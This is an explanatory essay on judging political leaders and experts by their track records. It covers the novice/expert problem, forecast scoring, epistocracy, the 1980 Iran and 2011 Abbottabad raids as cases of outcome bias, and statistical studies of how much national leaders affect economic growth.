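# Judging Rulers and Policy Experts by Their Track Records

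## What it takes to judge a ruler by results

A track record is a person's past forecasts or decisions and how they turned out. People use track records to choose surgeons, fund managers and football coaches, and many would like to do the same in politics, by keeping leaders under whom things went well and listening to advisers whose predictions came true. Voters do something like this at every election. Researchers have tried to do it more carefully by estimating how much national leaders change economic growth, asking historians to rank presidents, scoring political experts' forecasts, and comparing places that did and did not adopt a policy.

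In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Recognizing real expertise is harder in politics than in medicine because results arrive late, many people contribute to them, and citizens often disagree about whether a given result was good.

### The novice's problem

The modern version comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which describes a novice who hears two people claim expertise and contradict each other. The novice has no reliable opinions on the subject and no time to become an expert, so he has to judge the two speakers instead of the question. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence for doing so.

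The first kind of evidence is the speakers' arguments. A novice can't check most of the premises, but may notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That is some sign of greater knowledge, though a well-coached speaker can do the same. The second kind is agreement from other experts. The third is appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including the degrees and licences they award. The fourth is the speakers' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The fifth is the track record.

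Counting the experts on each side helps less than one might expect. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the expert affirm the claim should then triple a novice's odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable expert who works independently triples them again, to nine times the original odds. But a disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes leaves the odds unchanged. Goldman shows that a second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first expert is right than when the first expert is wrong. A novice may have little idea whether this is true of advisers from the same party or the same school of economics.

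Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best source of evidence about experts. A novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. In 2000, an ordinary person couldn't know whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can infer that this person knows things other people don't, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can feel the cold air after it is repaired. Once novices have checked a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or vouch for.

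Goldman acknowledged the idea's limits. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right, and in most disputes a novice will not have the records.

### Four questions about a political record

An astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is easy to judge. Everyone agrees on whether the eclipse happened, the astronomer didn't cause it, and nobody gets the right day a century ahead by guessing. The next eclipse will also obey the same laws as the last one. None of this can be taken for granted in government, so anyone judging a political track record has to settle four questions.

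**Judging a result requires a standard for what counts as good.** The philosopher Neil Levy discusses the COVID-19 lockdowns as an example in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). By his account, lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the virus but probably also slowed the economy and harmed people through isolation, and economists accused epidemiologists of leaving out the indirect harms. Anyone who calls the policy a success has to decide how much each of these effects matters. Historians who rank presidents also disagree about what good government is. Choosing one measure doesn't always settle the question, even if the measure is deaths, which are among the easiest outcomes to count. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, while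 other work finds that total mortality tends to fall in recessions.

**Did the ruler cause the result?** Suppose growth in an oil-exporting country rises from 2% to 5% a year after a new prime minister takes office. Judging the prime minister's effect requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if a different decision had been taken or, as here, a different person had been in charge. If the price of oil doubled in the same year, growth might have reached 4.5% under the losing candidate too, and the prime minister's own contribution would be half a point rather than three. This is an example of confounding, in which something other than the ruler's actions also affects the outcome, making the two effects hard to separate. Nobody can observe the 4.5%, so it has to be estimated, and much of the research on political track records consists of ways to do so.

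Confounding also affects simpler records, such as a mechanic's. A driver whose mechanic keeps recommending new brake pads could ask friends how often their mechanics do, but the friends may drive less or on flatter roads. Levy points out that a fair test would need a wide sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random. If the brakes work well afterwards, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, when a government carries out a costly reform smoothly, that is evidence that it can implement the reform, but not that the reform was needed.

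**Was it skill or luck?** Luck can make a sound decision turn out badly or a reckless one turn out well, and judging a decision by how it happened to turn out is called outcome bias. A correct answer is less likely to be luck when there are many wrong ones. In one of Goldman's examples, a doctor who picks the one effective drug from tens of thousands probably didn't guess. But political predictions often have only two possible answers. If 1,000 commentators call five elections by tossing coins, about 31 of them will get all five right and may be mistaken for experts.

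Good data on everyone's record would not necessarily solve this. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulated a community of scientists estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises their beliefs, some with more error than others, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's record, correctly scored. In one version the scientists rank their colleagues but form their beliefs alone, and in the other they also move towards the beliefs of the colleagues with the best records. Over 600 runs, following the best records made the community less accurate on average and weakened the link between scientists' reputations and their accuracy. Some scientists had good early records through luck, others copied them, and soon everybody believed much the same thing, so later tosses could barely separate good scientists from bad ones. Accuracy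 improved greatly when nobody followed anyone until after 50 tosses. Having half the scientists choose at random whom to listen to also helped, but less.

The simulation is simple, with a single coin and scientists who all work on the same problem, so it is better evidence that the trap exists than that any real profession has fallen into it. The remedy is hard to apply in politics because a head of government may face one banking crisis and no wars in a whole career, far fewer trials than the simulation's 50 tosses.

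**Would the skill carry over to the next task?** A record is useful only if the next problem resembles the old ones. During the pandemic, people argued over whether epidemiologists, economists or political scientists should advise on policy, and each group could point to successes in its own field. A critic can nearly always argue that the new case differs in a way that makes the old record irrelevant. Levy doubts that a layperson can recognize the cases where the critic is right, as critics sometimes are.

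### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest part of a track record to assess, because a forecaster usually doesn't influence the event, so there is no need to work out what the forecaster caused. The standard measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, averaged over all the forecasts. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. A forecast of complete certainty that turns out wrong scores 1, the worst possible score.

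The score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, about 80% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

It is possible to have one without the other. Take 100 countries, ten of which will have a coup next year, and three forecasters.

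- Ana gives every country a 10% chance. Ana's calibration is perfect, since 10% of the countries do have coups, but Ana has told nobody where to look. The Brier score is 0.09.
- Ben gives 20 countries a 40% chance, and eight of them have coups. Ben gives the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and two of them do. Ben is just as well calibrated as Ana and can also tell risky countries from safe ones. The score is about 0.07.
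- Cem gives 60% to each of the ten countries that will have coups and 40% to each of the rest. Cem's discrimination is flawless, as every coup country ranks above every other country. But the probabilities are far too high for the safe countries and too low for the others, and the score is 0.16, much worse than Ana's.

A government deciding which embassies to evacuate would probably rather have Cem's list than Ana's, regardless of their scores. Scores on different questions are also hard to compare. Ana earned 0.09 with no insight into any particular country, because coups are rare. An excellent forecaster of very close elections could get a worse score. Comparisons are fair only when people have answered the same questions, or when someone has adjusted for how hard the questions were.

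### Whether a layperson can read the record

Levy makes a more basic objection to Goldman's project, that novices cannot properly use any of the five kinds of evidence because doing so takes expertise they lack. For instance, to judge whether a consensus is independent enough to count, a novice has to know how much researchers in that field should rely on each other, which varies by field. Track records have the same weakness whenever the two sides dispute the results. People who deny climate change say that scientists have manipulated the temperature record, and an ordinary reader cannot check. Levy adds that disputes tend to end when the track record is obvious to everyone, so those that last are mostly ones the record can't do much to settle.

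According to Levy, people decide who was right by relying on sources they already trust. Those who trust the national academies and the mainstream press accept their account, but people who trust other sources may be just as conscientious about checking credentials and conflicts of interest and still accept a different account. Levy would therefore focus on institutions that make the signs of trustworthiness indicate actual reliability, much as trade associations and stock exchanges did once people had to do business with strangers.

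This is a strong objection to records that somebody assembles after the fact, choosing freely what to include. It is weaker when rivals agree beforehand on the question, the date and the source that will decide the answer. A layperson can then check the result about as easily as they can see whether a predicted eclipse happened. They still depend on somebody to pick questions that matter, and few rulers would agree to such terms.

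### Finding people fit to hold more power

The problem of identification is more serious in an epistocracy, a system that gives more formal political power to those who know more. The system's best-known defender, the philosopher Jason Brennan, compares voters to jurors. A defendant has a right not to be tried by a jury that is ignorant, irrational, mentally unfit for the task, immoral or corrupt, and Brennan thinks citizens have the same right not to be subject to such an electorate. Proposals for epistocracy include an exam for voters, extra votes for the better informed, and a council of experts with a veto over legislation.

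Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that nobody can identify the competent people, because competence requires more than knowledge. Levy's worry about novices doesn't apply here, since Kogelmann assumes that expert officials would do the selecting. If Brennan's immoral and corrupt electorates count as incompetent, a competent voter must reason well, follow current events, know some social science, know which policies are morally permissible, and be motivated to vote accordingly. An exam can test the first three and, with some difficulty, the fourth. It can't test motivation, because people who lack it will lie.

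Kogelmann argues that an outward sign of good motives, such as volunteering, stops being reliable once officials use it to decide who gets power. People who want the right to vote will volunteer whatever their motives, and after a while volunteers' motives will be no better than anyone else's. Kogelmann writes about voters, but the argument seems at least as strong for rulers, who have more to gain by faking. A politician with a spotless record in minor office may be honest, or may be waiting for more power before misbehaving.

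Brennan can reply that voters mostly vote for the common good anyway. Kogelmann checked the studies behind that claim and found that they show only that material self-interest explains little of people's political attitudes. In one of them, racial intolerance and political conservatism explained white Americans' opposition to busing children to desegregate schools better than self-interest did. Kogelmann does not conclude that democracy is better than epistocracy. An epistocracy that screened only for knowledge would remove some sources of bad decisions and might make others more frequent, and nobody has the evidence to say what the net effect would be.

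Scholars also disagree about whether the knowledge part can be tested. Julian Reiss, a philosopher of social science, argues that social scientists disagree about too much for anyone to say which voters know more. Gibbons (2021), in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, answers that enough politically relevant knowledge is uncontroversial to begin testing.

Adam Gibbons has also proposed extending experts' influence in a way that relies directly on track records. The proposal came out some months before Kogelmann's article and had a different target, critics who cite evidence that well-informed citizens are more partisan and more prone to motivated reasoning. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons 2022) suggests giving experts more power only through kinds of institution that have already done better than a less expert alternative. The main example is the independent central bank,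 and another is the city treasurer who is appointed rather than elected. For both, Gibbons draws on the economist Garett Jones, who reports that independent central banks are associated with lower inflation, steadier growth and fewer financial crises. Gibbons takes no position on whether Jones reads the data correctly, so the proposal provides a rule for deciding, but the case for any particular institution has to come from elsewhere.

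In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (2022), Gibbons largely agrees with Kogelmann that moral competence is much harder to test for than information, but adds that democratic elections don't guarantee it either. Even so, the earlier proposal avoids part of Kogelmann's difficulty. If the record belongs to an institution, nobody has to assess the motives of the people who run it, because the inflation figures already reflect the effects of those motives. The causal question remains, because countries that leave their central banks alone may differ from other countries in ways that also keep inflation low. In that case the bank, like the prime minister with the oil, gets credit it did not earn.

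## Two commando raids: judging a decision apart from its outcome

Luck can make a good decision turn out badly or a bad one turn out well, even when nobody doubts who made it. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decider could have known at the time, regardless of the result. Commando raids ordered by two American presidents show how hard decision quality is to judge.

In April 1980, Jimmy Carter sent a force to free more than 50 Americans whom Iranian militants were holding at the US embassy in Tehran. The force never reached the city, eight servicemen died, and Carter lost that year's election. In May 2011, Barack Obama sent a force to a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in search of the al-Qaeda leader Osama bin Laden. The force killed him, and no Americans died.

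### What Carter had to go on

By April the plan was for helicopters to fly into Iran at night, refuel in the desert, hide near Tehran for a day and bring everyone out the following night. General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Carter in late March that he was "not highly confident" of the operation, according to the *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. He had more confidence in the separate parts than in the whole, because the parts had to fit together on time. This worry was reasonable, because five stages that each have a 90% chance of working have only a 59% chance of all working.

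Early in 1980 Lieutenant General Philip Shutler, the Joint Staff's director of operations, had estimated a 60–70% chance of successful execution and a 15–30% chance of disruption. If any disruption would have ended the mission, the overall chance of success was between 42% and 60%. Shutler thought this too low to justify an attempt then, but warned that waiting until hostages had been hurt would make the odds much worse. It is unclear whether Carter saw the figures.

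A CIA memo of November 1979 had asked for such an explicit estimate. Its author recalled that before the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs gave the plan a "fair" chance. The military meant something like a D in college, but the White House took it as encouragement.

Carter chose the rescue over unattractive alternatives. According to the minutes published by the Office of the Historian, his advisers discussed a trade embargo, a return to the United Nations, a naval blockade and the mining of Iran's harbours at the meeting on 11 April. Defense Secretary Harold Brown pointed out that neither a blockade nor mining would solve the hostage problem. A few days earlier, Zbigniew Brzezinski had told Carter in a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a rescue might be the only realistic way to free the hostages within six months.

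Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was on holiday that day. He objected when he came back, in an exchange on 15 April recorded by the Office of the Historian. Vance said that the Red Cross had just found all the hostages well, that allies were about to impose sanctions, and that a raid would kill 5 to 15 hostages. Brown asked when he expected the hostages to be released, and Vance didn't know. Carter kept to his decision, and Vance submitted his resignation three days before the raid, according to an *Editorial Note* from the same office.

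### What chance decided in the desert

Eight helicopters took off, and the plan required six working ones at the refuelling site. According to the military's *After Action Report*, also published by the Office of the Historian, one crew landed and abandoned its helicopter after a warning of rotor blade failure. The others flew into dust clouds, where a second helicopter lost several instruments and turned back. A third reached the site with a failed hydraulic pump. That left five, and Carter agreed to call off the mission. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a refuelling plane, and the fire killed eight men.

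It is hard to say how unlucky this was. If each helicopter had an independent 10% chance of dropping out, the chance of having fewer than six left out of eight was about 4%, and Carter was very unlucky. If each had a 25% chance, the figure was about 32%, which ten helicopters would have cut to about 8%, and the force should have been larger. The dust threatened all the helicopters at once, so the real failures weren't fully independent. According to the Office of the Historian, which draws on Brzezinski's memoir, Carter and Brzezinski had raised the number from seven to eight at a briefing on 16 April but stopped there to protect secrecy. They had reason to worry about secrecy, since CIA director Stansfield Turner had called loss of surprise the plan's key risk in a *Memorandum for the Record*.

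A review group under Admiral James Holloway later examined the operation for the Joint Chiefs. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, the group judged the plan feasible but high-risk, and thought that more helicopters and better preparation for bad weather would have improved its chances. It also found the decision to go ahead justified, according to the text held by the Naval History and Heritage Command. But the review was technical. In the opening statement of the National Security Archive's copy, the group said it had not assessed the crisis at the national level, so its review could hardly settle whether Carter should have waited.

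Later verdicts have often been harsher. The Center for Israel Education's *April 24, 1980* blames poor training, planning and command, along with weather that "might have been anticipated". Holloway's group also criticized the weather planning, so that complaint isn't pure hindsight. But the group thought a plan with such faults could still be worth trying.

All the hostages came home alive in January 1981, as The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down* notes. Their safe return doesn't vindicate Vance, who couldn't have known of it in April. It is as poor a test of his advice as the crash is of Carter's decision.

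### Obama's odds

Obama's advisers also disagreed. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, quotes *The New Yorker*'s account of a meeting on 29 March 2011. Some wanted a raid, some wanted an airstrike, and others wanted to wait for better intelligence. Defense Secretary Robert Gates was among the strongest opponents of a helicopter raid. He reminded his colleagues that he had been in Carter's Situation Room in 1980.

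The main uncertainty was whether bin Laden was in the house. Intelligence officials' estimates ran from about 40% to 95%, and Obama told a television interviewer a week after the raid that it had been a 55–45 situation. The raid could have failed even if bin Laden was there, so by Obama's figure its chance of success was below 55%, well within the range calculated from Shutler's numbers for Carter's raid. The stakes were different, because a raid on the wrong house would have been a serious embarrassment, but there were no hostages there who could have been killed.

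Luck affected the Abbottabad raid too. One of the two helicopters carrying the assault team lost lift and came down in the compound, but nobody was badly hurt and the men carried on. A reserve helicopter helped fly them out, so the raid succeeded partly because of good planning. Still, a slightly worse landing might have killed a dozen men and left Obama with a disaster like Carter's, even though the advice he received before the raid would have been no different.

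### Experiments on outcome and hindsight

Psychologists have tested whether people can judge a decision apart from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have an operation that would extend his life by five years but killed 8% of patients, and his doctor decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the average rating by 0.70 points. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven also showed the bias.

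A student might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the questionnaire revealed, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, with decisions rated from −30 to 30. The choice to give up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost.

The last experiment is the closest to politics, because it asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate make choices for them. The classmate had already drawn a card from each of two decks, hoping for red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. Among students who heard that the classmate had started with the unknown deck and won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose next and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the loser had chosen better, because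 drawing black from the unknown deck was a reason to switch to the other one. The winner had also switched, even though drawing red was a reason to stay.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations. It was 0.53 in the original study, but the change of design makes the two hard to compare. When the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.77.

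Hindsight bias is a different error, the belief, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, gave students short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students were also told that one of the four had happened. English-speaking students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%. On average, being told that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points. When Fischhoff told other students to answer as if they didn't know the result, the shift was still 9.2 points.

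The evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's study and two failed ones. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failed ones, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons. Both failed replications looked at depressive symptoms and report their results in nearly the same words, so they may come from the same project.

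A critic of Carter may show both biases, first exaggerating how foreseeable the breakdowns were and then judging the decision even more harshly because men died. Knowing about these biases doesn't seem to help much. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes experiments in which psychologists told people about such biases and encouraged them to compensate, but the people still failed to do so.

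### When a result is fair evidence

Still, most people who judge a ruler can't see what the ruler knew, so they can reasonably treat a bad result as some evidence of a bad decision. American voters in 1980 had no access to the minutes or to Shutler's estimate. Careless plans fail more often than careful ones, so a voter who learned only that the mission had failed was right to think somewhat less of the planning.

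Baron and Hershey accept this, and add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to lie about what they knew. The reply holds when the judge lacks information that bears on the odds. It weakens as records become public, because a historian who knows the options, the estimates and the state of the helicopters has less to infer from the crash. It doesn't excuse the participants in the experiments, who had all the relevant information, though they may have been misapplying a sensible everyday rule. Only 44 of the participants in the study by Aiyer and colleagues said they shouldn't consider the outcome, and those 44 considered it anyway.

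### How many decisions it takes

A single result is weak evidence, even when it is fair evidence. Suppose that a good decision-maker succeeds 70% of the time and a mediocre one 50%, and that a new president is equally likely to be either. On these assumptions, the success of Obama's raid should raise the chance that he is a good decision-maker only from 50% to 58%, which is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5). The failure of Carter's raid should lower his chance only from 50% to 37.5%, which is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5).

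More decisions help, but slowly. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the good decider by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Seven successes in ten decisions move the odds from 1:1 to about 2.3:1, a probability of just under 70%. A probability of 95% requires odds of 19:1, or log odds of about 2.94. A good decider gains on average 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.082, in log odds per decision, so reaching 95% takes roughly 36 decisions. If the good decider succeeds only 60% of the time, it takes about 146.

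Hardly any ruler makes 36 comparable decisions. Carter launched only one hostage rescue. His wider record includes treaties, budgets and appointments, but these differ so much in difficulty that a simple success rate means little. A president who attempts only easy things will have a better rate than one who takes a 45% chance because every alternative is worse. The decisions also aren't independent, since the same advisers and economy affect many of them, and one failure changes the next choice. Economic growth is measured every year, but the figure is noisy. Many decisions have no clear result until the ruler has left office.

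### Judging the process instead

When there are too few results to judge a ruler by, a reviewer can assess how the ruler decided by looking at which options the advisers considered, what probabilities they gave, and what happened to people who disagreed. Carter's file is fairly good on options, mixed on dissent, and weakest on probabilities. Vance told Carter in March that he strongly opposed going ahead with a rescue at that point, and the two discussed it before the meeting on 11 April. But Vance was away when Carter made the decision and could object only afterwards. The minutes are full of words like "risky" and "confident", but nobody in these meetings gave Carter an overall chance of success.

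In March, Carter said he would not order a rescue unless the hostages were in imminent danger of death. Three weeks later he ordered one, citing national honour and how unlikely their release was. Even if the raid had worked, a reviewer would have to ask whether diplomacy had deteriorated enough in between to justify the change, because the result can't answer that question.

Records of how a decision was made can be incomplete or misleading, though. The Office of the Historian found no official record of the long briefing on 16 April at which Carter met the mission's commanders, so we know about it only from participants' memoirs. Much of what the public knows about Obama's deliberations comes from accounts people gave after the raid had succeeded, and Unredacted calls *The New Yorker*'s account "opaquely sourced".

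Some of Carter's paper trail was deliberately false. After he chose the rescue, his chief of staff met Iran's foreign minister in Paris and assured him that the United States would not attack. Washington then sent a message offering to discuss practical steps to end the crisis. The purpose was to deceive Tehran, but a historian who had only these documents would conclude that Carter was still giving diplomacy a chance. His advisers also thought about appearances at home and abroad. In the Office of the Historian's minutes for 15 April, Turner suggests that if the rescue failed, any retaliation should come the same day, to make the whole operation look less like a failure.

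A ruler who expected reviewers to judge a decision by its paperwork could go further and make the decision in private, then hold a meeting just to produce minutes. At the meeting, he could reject weak alternatives and hear from a dissenter who had no chance of changing the decision. Kogelmann's worry about volunteering applies here too, because a sign of good judgement becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for displaying it.

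Some of this is preventable. Advisers could deposit their estimates with an outside archive before the operation, and reviewers could read the file without being told the outcome. Neither step would show whether the estimates were accurate. That requires comparing them with results over many cases, which makes advisers easier to judge than presidents. An adviser who gives a numerical estimate for every operation over twenty years may leave hundreds of forecasts to score, while a president may order only a handful of raids.

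## National leaders and economic growth: separating skill from luck

Unlike commando raids, economic growth gives a new result every year, and voters, journalists and aid donors already use it to decide who governed well. But factors other than the leader also affect growth, which makes the figures hard to interpret. Three pairs of researchers have tried to isolate the leader effect, the part of an outcome such as growth that is due to who was in charge.

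### When leaders die in office

Comparing growth before and after a change of leader can mislead, because poor growth often causes the change. Incumbents are more likely to lose elections in recessions, and coups are more common when growth is slow. If a country removes its leader at the bottom of a slump, the successor may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Any unusual change in growth afterwards is therefore more likely to come from the change of leader. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken used 57 of these deaths. They left out 28 assassinations, because economic trouble might provoke an assassin, and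 20 other deaths that lacked enough growth data or came too soon after another leader's death.

Growth changed sharply after some of these deaths. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died in 1976. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after his death. Other cases are harder to interpret. Jones and Olken's 2004 draft of *Do Leaders Matter?* describes how Côte d'Ivoire's economy declined for 14 years under Félix Houphouët-Boigny. He spent heavily on a new capital and a giant basilica in his home town, but the prices of cocoa and coffee, the country's main exports, also collapsed in the same period. In Taiwan, little changed when Chiang Kai-shek died and his son took over, perhaps because the two men governed alike.

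Any single case could be a coincidence, so Jones and Olken tested all 57 deaths together. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The changes in growth around the deaths were larger than the normal fluctuations in those countries. The variance of the changes, a measure of their spread based on squared differences, was 31% higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference. From this, Jones and Olken calculated that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. (If leaders' quality follows a bell curve, about one leader in six is at least that good.) When they moved the dates of the deaths back five or six years as a check, the unusual changes disappeared.

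Growth fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average after a leader's death, as some countries got a better leader and others a worse one. The study is therefore good evidence that leaders differ, but it doesn't show which ones are good.

### Shuffling the order of leaders

Fifty-seven deaths is a small sample, and a sudden death may disrupt a government no matter who takes over. Jones and Olken still found effects when they ignored the first two years after each death. But Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, point to later work in which unexpected changes of leader reduced growth by an average of 0.2 points a year over five years. If successors were as likely to be better as worse, we would not expect growth to fall on average unless the change itself did some damage.

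Berry and Fowler therefore developed a test that uses every leader, not just those who died in office. The share of variation in growth that matches who was in office can be large even when leaders have no effect. When Berry and Fowler assigned American mayors to random periods in their own cities' histories, the mayors still "explained" 61% of the variation in employment growth. One reason is that some cities grow quickly for decades, so any mayor they have looks good. Another is that when terms are short, each mayor's average also reflects random ups and downs.

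The test uses this meaningless fit as its baseline:

1. Give each leader the average growth rate of their years in office, and measure how well these averages fit the yearly figures, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country. A leader who served eight consecutive years still serves eight consecutive years, but usually different ones.
3. Measure the fit again.
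4. Repeat the shuffle many times, and count how often the shuffled leaders fit better than the real ones.

The real terms should fit growth better than the shuffled ones only if leaders make a difference, because growth would then tend to shift when one leader actually replaced another.

For world leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real fit was 0.275 and the average shuffled fit was 0.244. Three of 1,000 shuffles fit better than the real order (P = 0.003). The gap between the two fits understates any leader effect, because shuffled terms overlap with real ones and so pick up part of it. Berry and Fowler therefore simulated leader effects of known size to see what gap each would produce. They concluded that differences between leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They also estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage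 points to annual growth, almost the same number Jones and Olken had reached with a different method.

The 24% is easy to misread because it is a ratio of standard deviations: 1.5 points is about a quarter of 6.0 points, the standard deviation of growth within countries. Researchers usually state explained variation as a share of the variance, which uses the squares of these numbers and gives only about 6%. If leaders explained 24% of the variance, a leader one standard deviation above average would add about 3 points a year, twice what either study reports. The 1.5 points is the safer figure to remember.

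Berry and Fowler also tested US governors and mayors. They found little evidence that governors affect income or employment in their states. Governors did differ in how much revenue they raised, and there were weaker signs that they affected federal aid (P = 0.040) and property crime (P = 0.038). Adjusting for the governor's party barely changed these results, so they seem to reflect differences between individuals. The revenue result is by far the strongest. A P value near 0.04 is not very surprising when one tests seven outcomes. Mayors had no detectable effect on any of the six outcomes tested, including employment, public salaries and crime, though the test is less able to detect small effects for mayors than for most other groups.

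It makes sense that governors would affect taxes more than total income, because they have much more control over taxes. A record is probably more informative when the official has more control over what it measures.

The test could wrongly detect leader effects if voters remove leaders after bad years in the mistaken belief that leaders affect growth. Terms would then line up with growth even though the leaders had no effect on it. Berry and Fowler simulated this using the actual link between growth and turnover. Their test wrongly found effects of world leaders 5.5% of the time, close to the 5% that its design allows, so this problem is unlikely to explain the main result.

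### Scoring individual leaders

Neither study shows whether any particular leader was good for growth. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to find out using a method that education researchers use to estimate how much individual teachers raise test scores. They compared each country's growth with that of its region in the same year, and treated the difference as the sum of the leader's effect, the country's usual advantage or disadvantage, and random noise.

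To see which scoring method worked best, researchers created simulated leaders whose true effects they knew. Crediting each leader with average growth in office, the measure most people use, gave a typical error of 3.22 points. Ignoring the growth data and assuming all leaders were equal gave an error of only 1.50 points. The best method had an error of 1.28 points, a fairly small improvement on treating everyone the same.

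The best method relies on shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy score towards the average in proportion to how noisy it is. Suppose that growth during a leader's five years in office was 4 points a year above average. Easterly and Pennings's simulations assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points for leader effects, 1 point for country effects and 5 points for yearly noise. Noise partly cancels out over time, so its variance is divided by the number of years. The share of the 4 points to credit to the leader is the variance due to leaders divided by the total variance:

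1.5² / (1.5² + 1² + 5²/5 years) = 2.25 / 8.25 = 0.27

The best estimate of the leader's contribution is 0.27 × 4, or about 1.1 points a year. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √(1 − 0.27), or about 1.3 points, so the 95% range runs from −1.4 to 3.6. This leader may well have been bad for growth and lucky. Even after 20 years of growth 4 points above average, the range would just include zero, because the country might have grown quickly under anyone. (The full method also uses growth under a country's other leaders to estimate its usual rate, which this example leaves out.)

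Easterly and Pennings applied the method to 646 leaders who had held office for at least three years since 1950. Only 44 (7%) had a contribution distinguishable from zero in the data, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. The published version, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), calculates the ranges in a way that depends less on the assumptions, and again finds that relatively few leaders stand out.

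Many of the leaders the 2020 paper singles out are surprises. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, had the highest score, at 3.25 percentage points of growth a year. Raoul Cédras, whose 1991 coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, had the lowest. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore also made the positive list. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people credit with China's boom, did not, because China's growth varied a lot from year to year and was also high under most of its other leaders. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon had negative scores, partly because Europe was growing so quickly while they were in office.

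These scores are imperfect measures of a leader's contribution to growth. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their method gives too little credit to leaders like Deng, who may have changed their countries permanently, because the benefits also appear in their successors' records. The method also credits leaders for the work of everyone else in their governments. Emílio Médici is on the positive list for Brazil's boom of the early 1970s, which many people attribute to his finance minister. The names on the list also depend on which source of growth data is used.

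### Why leaders can matter when their scores don't

The 57 deaths show how leaders can affect growth even though almost none of them can be scored. With yearly growth as noisy as in Jones and Olken's data, average growth would typically differ by about 3.8 percentage points between the five years before a death and the five years after, even if leaders had no effect. Leader effects of the size they estimated raise this difference to about 4.3 points. No one could tell from a single 4-point change whether the new leader caused it. Many deaths together can show that the changes are somewhat larger than chance alone would produce, but not which leaders were responsible.

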